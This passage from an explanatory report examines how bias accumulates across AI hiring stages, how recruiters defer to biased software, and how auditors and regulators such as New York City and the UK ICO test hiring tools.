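| Unqualified applicants who pass the resume screen | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Qualified people who then pass the interview | 360 of 400 (90%) | 225 of 300 (75%) |
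| Unqualified people who then pass the interview | 40 of 200 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Everyone who passes the interview | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 230 of 350 (65.7%) |
| Qualified applicants who pass both stages | 72% | 45% |

The interview's impact ratio is 0.99, so a vendor could truthfully report almost no gap in pass rates. Yet the interview rejects 25% of the qualified people from group B and only 10% of those from group A. The pass rates are nearly equal because the resume screen had already removed most of group B's unqualified applicants. As a result, 86% of group B's interviewees are qualified, compared with 67% of group A's.

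If group B's qualified applicants had passed the interview at the same rate as group A's, 54% of group B's qualified applicants would have got through both stages. So 18 points of the 27-point gap come from the resume screen and 9 from the interview.

An interview that treats equally qualified people the same can also look biased. If it passed 90% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified people from both groups, 80% of group B would pass, against 66.7% of group A. If the resume screen had also rejected every unqualified person from group B, 90% of group B would pass the interview. Group A's impact ratio would then be 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule.

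### How a later stage can cancel an earlier one

Suppose the resume screen again passes 400 of group A's qualified applicants and 300 of group B's, but the interview favours group B, passing 80% of its qualified people and 60% of group A's. Each group ends up with 240 qualified people, or 48% of the qualified people who applied. If the employer examines only the interview and changes it to pass 70% of qualified people from both groups, the final result becomes unequal, with 280 people from group A and 210 from group B.

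Equal totals don't compensate a group B applicant whom the resume screen wrongly rejected, because she never reaches the interview where her group is scored generously.

Offsetting biases may also not last. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of resumes for 24,024 job postings per model and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. The hiring bias reversed direction between older and newer generations of models. If the biases in an employer's resume screen and interview roughly cancel out, a software update could therefore make both favor the same group.

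Employers sometimes correct a gender gap by requiring a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) studies how much of that correction remains after the next stage, using records of 799,000 applicants to 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict from resumes who had passed the initial screen, and another to predict who had passed the first interview. They used these models to simulate equal shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of the applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, they made up only 36% of the finalists.

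The simulated hiring manager holds men and women to the same standard. Women's share falls between the shortlist and hiring because the screen has to lower its pass mark for women to make them half the shortlist. If the manager looks for the same things as the screen, those extra women score lower with the manager too. In the researchers' theoretical model, an equal shortlist has no effect on who gets hired if the screen's and the manager's criteria are identical, and half the hires are women if the criteria are unrelated. The estimated correlation between the two sets of criteria averaged 0.43.

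Women's share falls from 50% to 41% at the simulated interview, so they pass it at about 0.7 times men's rate, but counted from the application, their chances are about 1.5 times men's. Two auditors of the same process could report bias in opposite directions, depending on where they started counting.

The estimate of 0.43 may be too high, since both models used only resumes and could not learn what managers noticed in the interview. If so, a balanced shortlist would have a more lasting effect than in the simulation. Still, employers that use one language model to rank resumes and grade interviews may get two scores that agree closely, so the interview could undo a correction made at the resume stage. The interview would also add less information about who can do the job, which is why Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend accurate screens whose assessments differ from the manager's.

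### When fair stages make a fair process

An employer can't easily redesign a whole hiring process at once, so it matters whether making each stage fair is enough. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) found that it is, under certain conditions. The paper compares only qualified people, dividing a qualified minority applicant's chance of passing by a qualified majority applicant's. These ratios multiply across stages, as selection rates do. In the table above, the ratio was 300/400, or 0.75, at the resume screen and 75/90, or 0.83, at the interview. Their product is 0.625, which equals 45% divided by 72%.

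If every one of these ratios is 1, the whole process gives qualified people from both groups the same chance. This holds only if "qualified" means qualified for the job at every stage. A resume screen might treat everyone with a good resume alike and still reject capable people who never had advice on how to write one.

In one example, 100 people apply, 10 of them from a minority group, and the company interviews 20 and hires 2. With no special treatment, the minority group can expect 0.2 hires. If minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, the group can expect 0.5. If the minority applicants who are interviewed are then only a third as likely as the others to be hired, the expected number falls back to 0.2. On average, the result is the same whichever stage has the boost. But a later stage can help only the people who reach it. If the resume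 screen lets through only one person from a group, the group may still end up far behind even if that person is certain to succeed at the interview.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition of fairness under which individuals with similar qualifications should have similar chances. They proved that decisions that are each fair by this standard can form an unfair system, and that unfair decisions can sometimes combine into a fair one. This can happen when people apply to several employers and what matters is getting at least one job.

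Suppose one applicant has a 10% chance of success with each employer and a slightly weaker applicant has a 5% chance. That five-point gap may fairly reflect the difference between them. But after ten independent applications, the stronger applicant has a 65% chance of at least one success and the weaker has 40%. The gap has grown to 25 points, although their chances with each employer have not changed. It shrinks if they keep applying, but few people can apply for hundreds of jobs.

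Groups can diverge in the same way. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while in group A half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance. Both groups succeed 75% of the time at any one employer, so no employer would see a gap in its own figures. But after two applications, 93.75% of group B have at least one acceptance, compared with 87.5% of group A.

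An employer may use fair tests and still choose unfairly whom to interview. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) considers an employer whose final interview is accurate but expensive. If the share of test passers who are qualified is even slightly higher in group A than in group B, an employer that wants the fewest interviews per hire would interview only people from group A.

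They look for ways to fix such a process by changing who moves on, without changing its tests. In one example, a test passes every qualified person from group A but only 80% of those from group B, and it passes half of the unqualified people in both groups. The employer could equalise qualified people's chances by advancing a random 80% of group A's passers, or by advancing everyone from group B. If half of each group is qualified, about 64% of the people interviewed would be qualified under the random cut, and 57% if everyone from group B advanced. The random cut means fewer interviews with unqualified people, but it turns away a fifth of group A's qualified people at random.

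Both methods require knowing each applicant's group, and employers in the United States risk breaking the law if they treat applicants differently by group. Blum and colleagues show that the best policy that ignores group can be much worse, and in some cases has to skip the tests entirely. Improving the test is therefore usually more practical than adjusting who passes it.

Giving one group more tests is another option. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2020), in *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness*, consider tests that are noisier for one group, as interview scores could be for people whose accents speech recognition handles badly. They prove that if an employer gives both groups the same number of tests and applies the same rule, the groups' outcomes will differ. Giving more tests to the group with noisier scores can equalise the error rates. But extra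 tests take time, and many applicants already drop out when an employer adds an interview.

### When every employer rejects the same person

Applying elsewhere after failing one employer's assessment helps less if the next employer uses the same vendor. At pymetrics' average rejection rate of 41.8%, two unrelated assessments would both reject an applicant about 17% of the time. If the two employers shared a model, both would reject the applicant 41.8% of the time, because the vendor would run it on the same stored play data.

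Bommasani and colleagues measured systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them, among people who applied to several pymetrics positions. They found 42 models that served more than one employer, but few people were scored by the same model twice. Most repeated rejections therefore came from different models that gave similar weight to the same features of an applicant's game play.

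Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four, compared with about 3% if decisions were independent and made at the average rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten, compared with far less than 0.1%. These comparisons are rough because some positions reject more people than others. The researchers' benchmark accounts for this by using the pass rates of the positions people actually applied to, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was above it for every number of applications.

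The result for ten applications is the best known, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% rejected everywhere is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom were rejected everywhere. Both groups are small parts of the data, since 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position.

The benchmark assumes that everyone who applies for a position has the same chance of passing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one would fail more often than average even if every employer used a different vendor. Some of the excess may therefore come from differences in suitability rather than from the shared vendor.

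Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment to show that the excess is unusual. In that experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the rate of systemic rejection matched the benchmark. But Kline and colleagues had designed their resumes to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. The comparison supports the benchmark's arithmetic, but it doesn't show that real applicants would avoid repeated rejection if employers used separate vendors.

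The researchers also asked pymetrics to run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939. No one failed every model. The least successful person passed 52, or about 11%. If ten models were picked at random, that person would have about a one-in-three chance of failing all of them.

Since nobody applies for every job, they then limited each person to models that had at least one applicant in common with the models that person had already encountered, an average of 145. In that case, an applicant needs 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. Even then, the result is only one recommendation, which may just lead to a human looking at the application.

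These figures combine all racial groups. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them, but the study does not establish how much more often they were rejected everywhere.

### When different vendors use similar language models

Employers could use different vendors and still get similar decisions if those vendors build their products on similar language models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different companies. Each model received a job vacancy and two candidate profiles and chose which candidate to interview. The researchers drew realistic skills, degrees and job histories for 76 occupations, then varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They ran each comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the candidates halfway through.

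A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. This would happen to about 1% of candidates if each model had its own random preference between the two candidates being compared, and to about half if all ten models always agreed.

The rate was 5.6% for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 17.3% after post-training, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and act as an assistant. Most of this increase came from better agreement about who fitted the job. A candidate's match with the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' choices and 16.5% in post-trained models' choices. This may help employers, but a borderline applicant gains little from applying to ten employers if all ten choose the same people.

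Bias still affected who was excluded. Exclusion rates for post-trained models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, and averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, while the models tended to favour Black and female candidates. An audit of only race and gender could therefore miss the largest gap, which was by age.

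These percentages don't forecast how many people real employers would exclude. Each candidate had only one rival, the same one for all ten models, whereas a real applicant faces different competitors for each job. The profiles were short lists of facts, not full resumes. The models were also small enough to run on one chip, and the best commercial models may behave differently. The result is stronger evidence that similar training makes models agree and that age bias can spread this way.

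### Do recruiters correct biased advice?

A human decision between two automated stages could stop bias from building up. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. They asked 528 people to use resumes to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Some also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured White or non-White candidates. HR Dive reports that people favoured neither group when they chose alone or had advice from an unbiased AI. Those advised by a moderately biased AI matched its preferences. When the bias was severe,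 they followed the AI about 90% of the time, so their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

A simple calculation shows how little this level of review can achieve. Suppose software recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. A reviewer follows the recommendation with probability $f$ and otherwise passes half of each group. The ratio after review is

$$\frac{0.4f + 0.5(1-f)}{0.6f + 0.5(1-f)}$$

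If the reviewer follows the software 90% of the time, the ratio rises only to 0.69. To raise it to 0.80, the reviewer would have to ignore the software in about 44% of cases.

The participants chose candidates from each group equally often without AI, which is good evidence that the recommendations caused the bias. But they were judging resumes in an experiment, and professional recruiters might behave differently when they have to work with the person they choose. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, a 2024 paper, cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI sometimes accepted its advice by default when its recommendations were inconsistent.

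Other evidence suggests recruiters can make selection fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, recruiters gave interview scores less weight when an AI had conducted the interview. So people don't always defer to software. They may be more likely to defer when a recommendation is the quickest way through a large pile of applications, which is also when employers most want to use these tools.

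Bias in an earlier score can also count twice if a recruiter sees that score. Suppose the hiring game scores group B too low. Some people from group B fail because of it, and those who pass reach the interview with lower scores than they deserve. If the interviewer sees these scores, they are disadvantaged again. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines a similar effect in resume screening, where a language model's summary of a resume can vary with the candidate's name and so affect the hiring decision. Employers can partly prevent this by hiding earlier scores and summaries until the interviewer has made a judgment.

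### From the resume screen to the offer

No published study appears to have followed the same applicants from an AI resume screen through an AI-scored interview to a job offer and compared groups at every stage. Direct evidence covers only single stages or pairs of stages, so claims about how bias accumulates over the whole process rest on arithmetic, theory and simulation.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis come closest to answering this. Their records run from the initial screen to the offer. A typical job had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the screen, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers. But people made the decisions, and the analysis covers only the screen and the first interview, assuming that later stages were unbiased. Bommasani and colleagues' data stop at the vendor's recommendation. Aka and colleagues followed applicants from an AI interview to a human one, but had too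 few finalists to compare groups reliably.

Such a study is difficult because few applicants reach the end of the process. If 1% of group A and 0.8% of group B receive offers, the impact ratio is 0.80, but researchers would need about 35,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Few employers have that many applicants for one job. Parasurama and Ipeirotis had enough records to compare men and women, but only by pooling many jobs, which can hide gaps at individual positions.

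## How can these tools be audited, and what does each method miss?

An auditor might count who passed, compare scores with later job performance, submit altered recordings or read the vendor's source code. These methods test different things. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a lack of consensus on how to perform an audit, so quality varies and auditors may face liability for false assurance. Two competent auditors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same interview tool.

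### Counting who passes

An outcome audit needs the position, the applicant's group and the result for each application. For each position, the auditor calculates the selection rates and the impact ratio, tests whether chance could explain the gap, and corrects for the number of positions tested. This doesn't require access to the software, so an employer can do it alone. Bommasani and colleagues used this method on the pymetrics data and found gaps at individual positions that didn't show up in the pooled figures.

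Many jobs attract too few applicants for a significance test on selection rates to work well. Suppose 150 of 300 people from group A pass a scored interview, and 12 of 30 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.80. The gap of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.096, which gives a z of about 1.0, below the usual threshold of 1.96. If those were the true pass rates, an audit of this size would find a statistically significant gap less than one time in five.

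The auditor needs about 385 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Even with an unlimited number of applicants from group A, the auditor would need about 190 from group B. If group B had only 30, the gap would be significant only if nine or fewer of them passed, an impact ratio of 0.60 or less.

Small samples also cause false alarms. If both groups had the same 50% chance of passing, group B's pass rate would still fall below four-fifths of group A's in about one such audit in seven. Auditors should therefore publish a range with each ratio. The example's results are compatible with any true ratio from about 0.5 to 1.3, so reporting only "no significant adverse impact" would be misleading.

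Applicants' demographic labels can be wrong as well as missing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that several vendors guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. Its report *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) concludes that such guesses are not accurate enough for monitoring bias.

Wrong demographic labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size pass at rates of 60% and 42%, a ratio of 0.70. If the vendor's software mislabels 20% of each group as the other, the apparent rates are 56.4% and 45.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.81, so the tool seems to meet the four-fifths rule. An optional demographic survey after the assessment, which the ICO recommends, avoids this error, but some applicants won't answer it.

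Even complete and accurate pass rates can't show whether a score measures ability. Software that passed people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors* (2026) is a buyer's guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the US professional body for workplace psychologists. It lists a lack of group differences as a red flag when the cause is a lack of validity.

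### Comparing scores with job performance

A validation study checks whether scores predict how well people do the job. To look for bias, the auditor collects performance ratings for people the employer hired and fits one equation to both groups:

$$P = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 G + b_3 (S \times G)$$

$P$ is a person's performance, $S$ is their interview score, and $G$ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If $b_3$ isn't zero, an extra point on the interview predicts a different gain in performance for each group, so the two lines have different slopes. If $b_3$ is zero but $b_2$ isn't, people with the same score perform differently on average depending on their group, so the lines have different intercepts.

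An auditor needs to test both the slope and the height of the line relating scores to job performance in each group. Suppose performance equals 20 plus half of a person's true skill, and group A's scores equal true skill. If speech recognition lowers every score in group B by ten points, group B's line has the same slope as group A's but lies five points higher. If the software instead moves group B's scores halfway towards 50, group B's slope is 1.0 rather than 0.5. Avery and colleagues tested only the slopes when they compared interview scores with later jobs, so they could have missed a gap in later jobs between men and women with the same score.

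The main obstacle to checking whether scores predict job performance equally well for different groups is that employers have performance records only for the people they hired. Suppose a score one standard deviation higher on the interview predicts performance that is 0.3 standard deviations higher in group A and 0.1 higher in group B. If the employer hired people regardless of their scores, an auditor would need about 390 hires from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it hired only from the top half of the scores, the auditor would need about 1,080 from each group, because the hires' scores would vary less. Few employers hire that many people for one job.

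Sarah Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the software. She told HR Dive that they should probably repeat this regularly, since the work is likely to change faster than the algorithm does.

SIOP advises employers to require a validity study in their own organisation, and warns that vendors may show only their most successful studies. Selective reporting can make a weak test look good. Suppose a vendor runs 20 studies with 100 people each, and the true correlation between scores and performance is 0.10. The best study would show a correlation of about 0.29 by chance.

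Small employers would struggle to follow this advice. A company that hires 20 people a year would need decades to collect enough data, and SIOP says that evidence from other organisations won't be a sufficient defence if someone challenges the test. Employers could run joint studies for similar jobs, but each would still need to show that the results apply to its own work. The evidence for games is weaker still. SIOP finds insufficient evidence that turning assessments into games makes them consistently more effective than traditional tests, and that the games sometimes do worse.

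A validation study can also miss bias if it relies on ratings from supervisors who share the interview raters' prejudice. Adding a measure that doesn't depend on supervisors' ratings, such as sales or error rates, can help, though managers may skew these too by giving some groups better customers or easier work.

### Changing one feature at a time

In a counterfactual test, an auditor submits two versions of the same interview that differ in only one feature and compares their scores. Submitting an identical recording twice shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The test requires no performance records or group labels for real applicants.

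Comparing pairs also requires far fewer recordings. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across applicants, an accent lowers them by 0.1, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.3. An auditor would need about 70 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With two separate groups of applicants, the auditor would need about 1,570 people in each.

When Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio's video software, adding a bookshelf to the picture changed the personality scores. An auditor can also submit an answer that should fail. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann, a co-author, tested automated phone interview software. The software gave her a score for "English competency" even when she spoke only German or Chinese. Her test revealed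 a serious flaw without a large sample or the vendor's help.

Auditors who change one feature at a time find effects only for the features they choose, and they can miss other differences between groups. Someone who grew up in another country may differ in accent, work experience and the way she tells stories. If the software marks down how she structures an answer, changing only the accent won't reveal it. Artificial voices may also not resemble real ones, a possible weakness of the voice-cloning experiment by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues.

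Tests of real employers have mostly involved written applications. Bommasani and colleagues report that Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment with fictitious resumes found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. An invented applicant can't easily attend an interview, so these tests usually end with the invitation. Vendors could let auditors submit recordings directly, but this would test only the software, not how recruiters use the scores.

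### Scoring the same person twice

If a tool measures a lasting trait, the same person should get about the same score twice. Rhea and colleagues tested this with Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from a resume or a social media profile. Neither scores interviews, but both claim to measure similar traits, as some interview tools do.

The researchers started from how employers use the products and what the vendors assume. For example, an employer can rank one applicant by a resume and another by a LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if both sources give a person the same score. The researchers collected material from 94 graduate students at New York University, changed one thing at a time, and compared the scores. They used a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable level, both taken from a standard textbook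 on psychological measurement.

The table shows the range of rank correlations across the personality traits each product scored.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the resume | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Resume or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same resume, about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
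| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's score for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to about 60 for two people when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and roughly halved for two others. The average score stayed about the same, so comparing averages would have missed these changes.

Some of Humantic AI's figures in the third row are too high because 57 of the 84 resumes contained a reference to LinkedIn, and the software copied information from linked profiles. Among the 27 resumes without a LinkedIn reference, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, which is close to no relationship.

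Suppose an employer passes the top half of applicants, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with correlation $r$. The share of people who pass on one occasion and fail on the other is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

That is a third of applicants with a correlation of 0.50, and about 14% even at 0.90. The textbook minimum therefore does not protect applicants near the pass mark very well.

A stable score can still be biased. If software takes ten points off every applicant with a certain accent on each attempt, the correlation between two attempts can still be perfect. A stable score may also have nothing to do with the job, as when a tool ranks people by height. But a very unstable tool can't be a good basis for decisions, so an auditor can reject it without any data on job performance.

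The researchers also compared groups, which can show whether scores are less dependable for some people. Two of the correlations between Humantic AI scores taken a month apart were slightly below 0.95 for the 33 participants who weren't native English speakers, but above it for the full sample. Both the group and the difference are too small to establish bias. All the participants were graduate students in technical subjects at one university, and the analysis left out people for whom the software failed to produce a profile.

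An auditor could test interview software in the same way, by submitting a recording in two file formats or having people repeat an interview a week later. AI interviewers are harder to test because they choose their own follow-up questions. Two scores may differ because the questions changed, the applicant improved with practice or the grader was inconsistent. Regrading the same transcript several times would test the grader's consistency alone. SIOP recommends asking all candidates consistent questions, which AI interviewers don't do when they improvise follow-ups.

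### Looking inside with the vendor's help

If a vendor cooperates, auditors can read its source code, examine the training data and rebuild a model to see whether it behaves as the company claims. They can also feed the software biased data to test its safeguards. Wilson and colleagues did this at pymetrics and confirmed that the safeguards worked on the company's test data, but the results could still differ with real applicants for particular jobs.

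Auditors with access to the training process can find mistakes that are hard to detect from outside. The ICO describes a company that matched people to jobs and split its database at random into data for training, testing and validation. It wasn't clear how the company kept the three sets apart, or whether each represented the population. If a company tests a model on people from its training data, the results will look better than they should, and problems with accuracy or bias may go unnoticed.

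Inspecting the scoring system itself works best for older designs. An auditor can list the weights in a ridge regression and find out which words raise a score. With a large language model, the interview vendor may have only a prompt and a connection to another company's model. Reading the prompt can reveal a poor criterion, such as "near-native" English for a job that doesn't need it, but not how the model responds to a particular dialect. The auditor still has to run tests and repeat them whenever the model changes.

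### Inspections by a regulator

The ICO audited developers and providers of recruitment AI, with their agreement, between August 2023 and May 2024. Inspectors read their policies and design documents, interviewed staff and examined evidence such as system specifications. The products included hiring games, transcript scoring, and software that assessed personality from the language and tone of video interviews.

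The ICO found that many providers monitored accuracy and bias, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum. But one provider had launched a tool without a formal accuracy test because it was considered "at least better than random". Another had never tested for bias itself and relied on an outside organisation that used only artificial data. Tests on artificial data can reveal some programming errors, but not how real applicants fare.

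The inspectors made 296 recommendations, covering privacy and security as well as fairness. Companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, but acceptance doesn't show that the tools became less biased. The ICO followed up with companies that had significant outstanding problems and confirmed that they had started work on them. The published findings describe what companies did to check for bias, but give no pass rates by group or test results for individual products. The ICO left out generative AI and emotion detection in video interviews, so the audits don't cover the newest AI interviewers.

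The ICO's follow-up, *Recruitment rewired*, covers more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. It describes the exercise as "not an audit or investigation". Many of these employers were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Volunteers are likely to be more confident in their practices than other employers, so the problem may be worse elsewhere.

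The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* (2026) reports that many employers asked developers about bias testing, ran trials or monitored results, sometimes with monthly reviews. The regulator did not fully explore how accurate the tools were. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably using automated decisions, and that they committed to acting on its recommendations.

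A regulator can ask many companies the same questions and find problems in contracts and record-keeping that academics rarely see. But an inspection based on documents is limited by the tests the company has already run. To find out whether a tool scores applicants with Scottish or Nigerian accents too low, inspectors would need to run their own recordings through it or obtain the applicants' records.

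### From application to offer

Auditing the whole process means recording every applicant's group, invitation, completed steps, scores and final result, then comparing groups both at each stage and from the application onwards. This is the only method here that shows whether people drop out before the software scores them and whether recruiters correct its decisions. The starting point can change the measured gap. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the gap between men and women was wider among everyone invited than among those who finished the interview.

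The ICO describes an employer whose chat-based tool rated applicants green, amber or red. A red rating didn't necessarily rule someone out, but the employer didn't track how often reviewers offered jobs to red-rated applicants. Without that number, nobody could tell whether the reviewers were making their own decisions or just confirming the software's. If none of 300 red-rated applicants got an offer, the employer could be fairly sure that the offer rate for such applicants was below 1%.

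A stronger design randomly assigns applicants to the new tool or the old process, as Jabarian and Henkel did in the Philippines. This can measure how an AI interviewer affects offers, including through drop-outs, but it needs many applicants from each demographic group to show whether the effect differs between groups.

An audit of the whole hiring process can miss biases that cancel out between stages, so employers also need results for each stage, which often requires more applicants than they have. Such an audit can't count people who never applied because they had heard about the AI interview.

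### What personnel psychologists recommend

Psychologists had standards for employment tests long before AI interviews existed. The American Psychological Association has adopted the current fifth edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) as an official statement on employment testing. SIOP's newer guide for buyers of AI tools applies this approach in 13 questions on topics such as reliability, validity, group differences, accommodations and the vendor's expertise.

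SIOP argues that a difference in average scores isn't illegal if the assessment is job-related, and that equal averages don't make an assessment good. This is a useful correction to audits that only compare pass rates. But SIOP represents the profession that carries out validation studies, so it has an interest in employers buying more of them. An employer could also use the argument to excuse a gap in scores before showing that the test predicts performance.

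Richard Landers and Tara Behrend, two workplace psychologists, proposed a broader framework in *Auditing the AI auditors* (2023). *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Erdman, 2022) summarises the framework's 12 components in three categories. One covers how developers create the AI, how it processes information and what it predicts. Another covers how people use it, whom its decisions affect and why. The last covers the cultural context, respect for the people affected and the scientific quality of the vendor's evidence. Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to apply the framework during development and independent outside auditors to do so afterwards.

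Considering how employers use a tool matters because the tool can accurately predict the wrong target. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* argues that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen a system's objective may certify an unequal policy. For example, a hiring model might perfectly predict managers' ratings even if managers give higher ratings to people who socialise with them after work. Landers and Behrend's framework gives auditors a reason to examine the choice of target, but two auditors could still disagree about which qualities a job requires.

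### Should vendors pay their own auditors?

Vendors control much of the evidence auditors need, and they have an interest in passing. Rhea and colleagues cite researchers who doubt the credibility of internal audits because of that interest. They also cite the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who wants both internal and external audits, with the external ones ideally done by a new certifying authority.

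About a week into tests by Rhea and colleagues, Humantic AI discovered the audit and offered to collaborate. To avoid a conflict of interest, the researchers declined and paid about $3,000 for ordinary subscriptions to the two products. Collaborating might have given them access to the company's data and models. Without that access, they had to work out from experiments why its scores changed. They also couldn't rule out that the company had altered its software after discovering the audit, though they had no reason to think it had.

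Pymetrics paid its auditors in advance, which removed one way of putting pressure on them, but the agreed scope excluded questions that later turned out to matter. Control over the scope can therefore matter as much as payment. Auditors of hiring tools have no common standards like those in financial auditing, which limit how far a client can shop around for a favourable method even though the client pays the auditor.

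Bommasani and colleagues avoided both problems because pymetrics gave them data and had no veto over the findings. However, their access depended on the company's goodwill. They warn that publishing critical results may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Such access would help most with outcome audits, though researchers would still need accurate information about applicants' demographic groups.

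### Which methods can detect which bias

Few employers could afford every method, so the choice should depend on the kind of bias they have most reason to expect.

| Source of bias | Methods that can detect it | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice in the ratings a model learned from | Validation against job performance, inspection of training data | Supervisors or most raters may share the prejudice |
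| Words or game play that reveal an applicant's group | Outcome audit for each job, inspection of the model | Pass rates alone don't show the cause of a gap |
| Speech recognition errors | Counterfactual voice test, human check of transcripts | Artificial voices may differ from real ones |
| Glasses, lighting or background | Counterfactual test | Auditors may not think to vary the right feature |
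| Wording or dialect | Counterfactual test with rewritten answers | Rewriting may change the content |
| Scores that vary for irrelevant reasons | Stability test | Consistent bias looks stable |
| Real applicants who differ from the test data | Outcome audit for each job | Small groups, missing group labels |
| A test of something the job doesn't need | Validation against job performance | Requires many hires |
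| A game that penalises a disability | Counterfactual test, such as delaying each key press | One altered feature can't represent every disability |
| Applicants who drop out | Whole-process audit | People who never applied |
| Recruiters who simply follow the score | Whole-process audit that tracks offers to low scorers | Cases where software and recruiters share a bias |
| Rejection by every employer that uses one vendor | Outcome audit across employers | Requires the vendor's records |

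## Who is required to check these tools, and has it worked?

New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring software. The other laws in the table mostly require employers to tell applicants about the software, ban certain uses, or let people sue afterwards.

| Law | What it requires for scored interviews and games | Independent audit? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
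| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice to applicants | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, video interview act | Notice, explanation and consent before AI analyses a video | No | In force since 2020 |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment | Notice, and no discriminatory results | No | In force since January 2026, draft rules postponed in June |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation of rejections, human review on request | No | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
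| California, civil rights regulations | No discriminatory effect, four years of records | No | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy regulations | Notice and, in some cases, a right to opt out | No | Employers have until 1 January 2027 |
| US, Title VII | Justification for any method with a disparate impact | No | In force, with little federal enforcement |
| EU, ban on inferring emotions | No reading of emotions from face, voice or body | No | In force since February 2025 |
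| EU, duties for high-risk systems | Bias checks on data, documentation, human oversight | No, vendors assess themselves | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs at an office in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it in the past year. The law covers screening at any stage, so it can apply to hiring games and scored interviews. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results and, at least 10 business days before using the tool, tell applicants who live in the city which characteristics it assesses.

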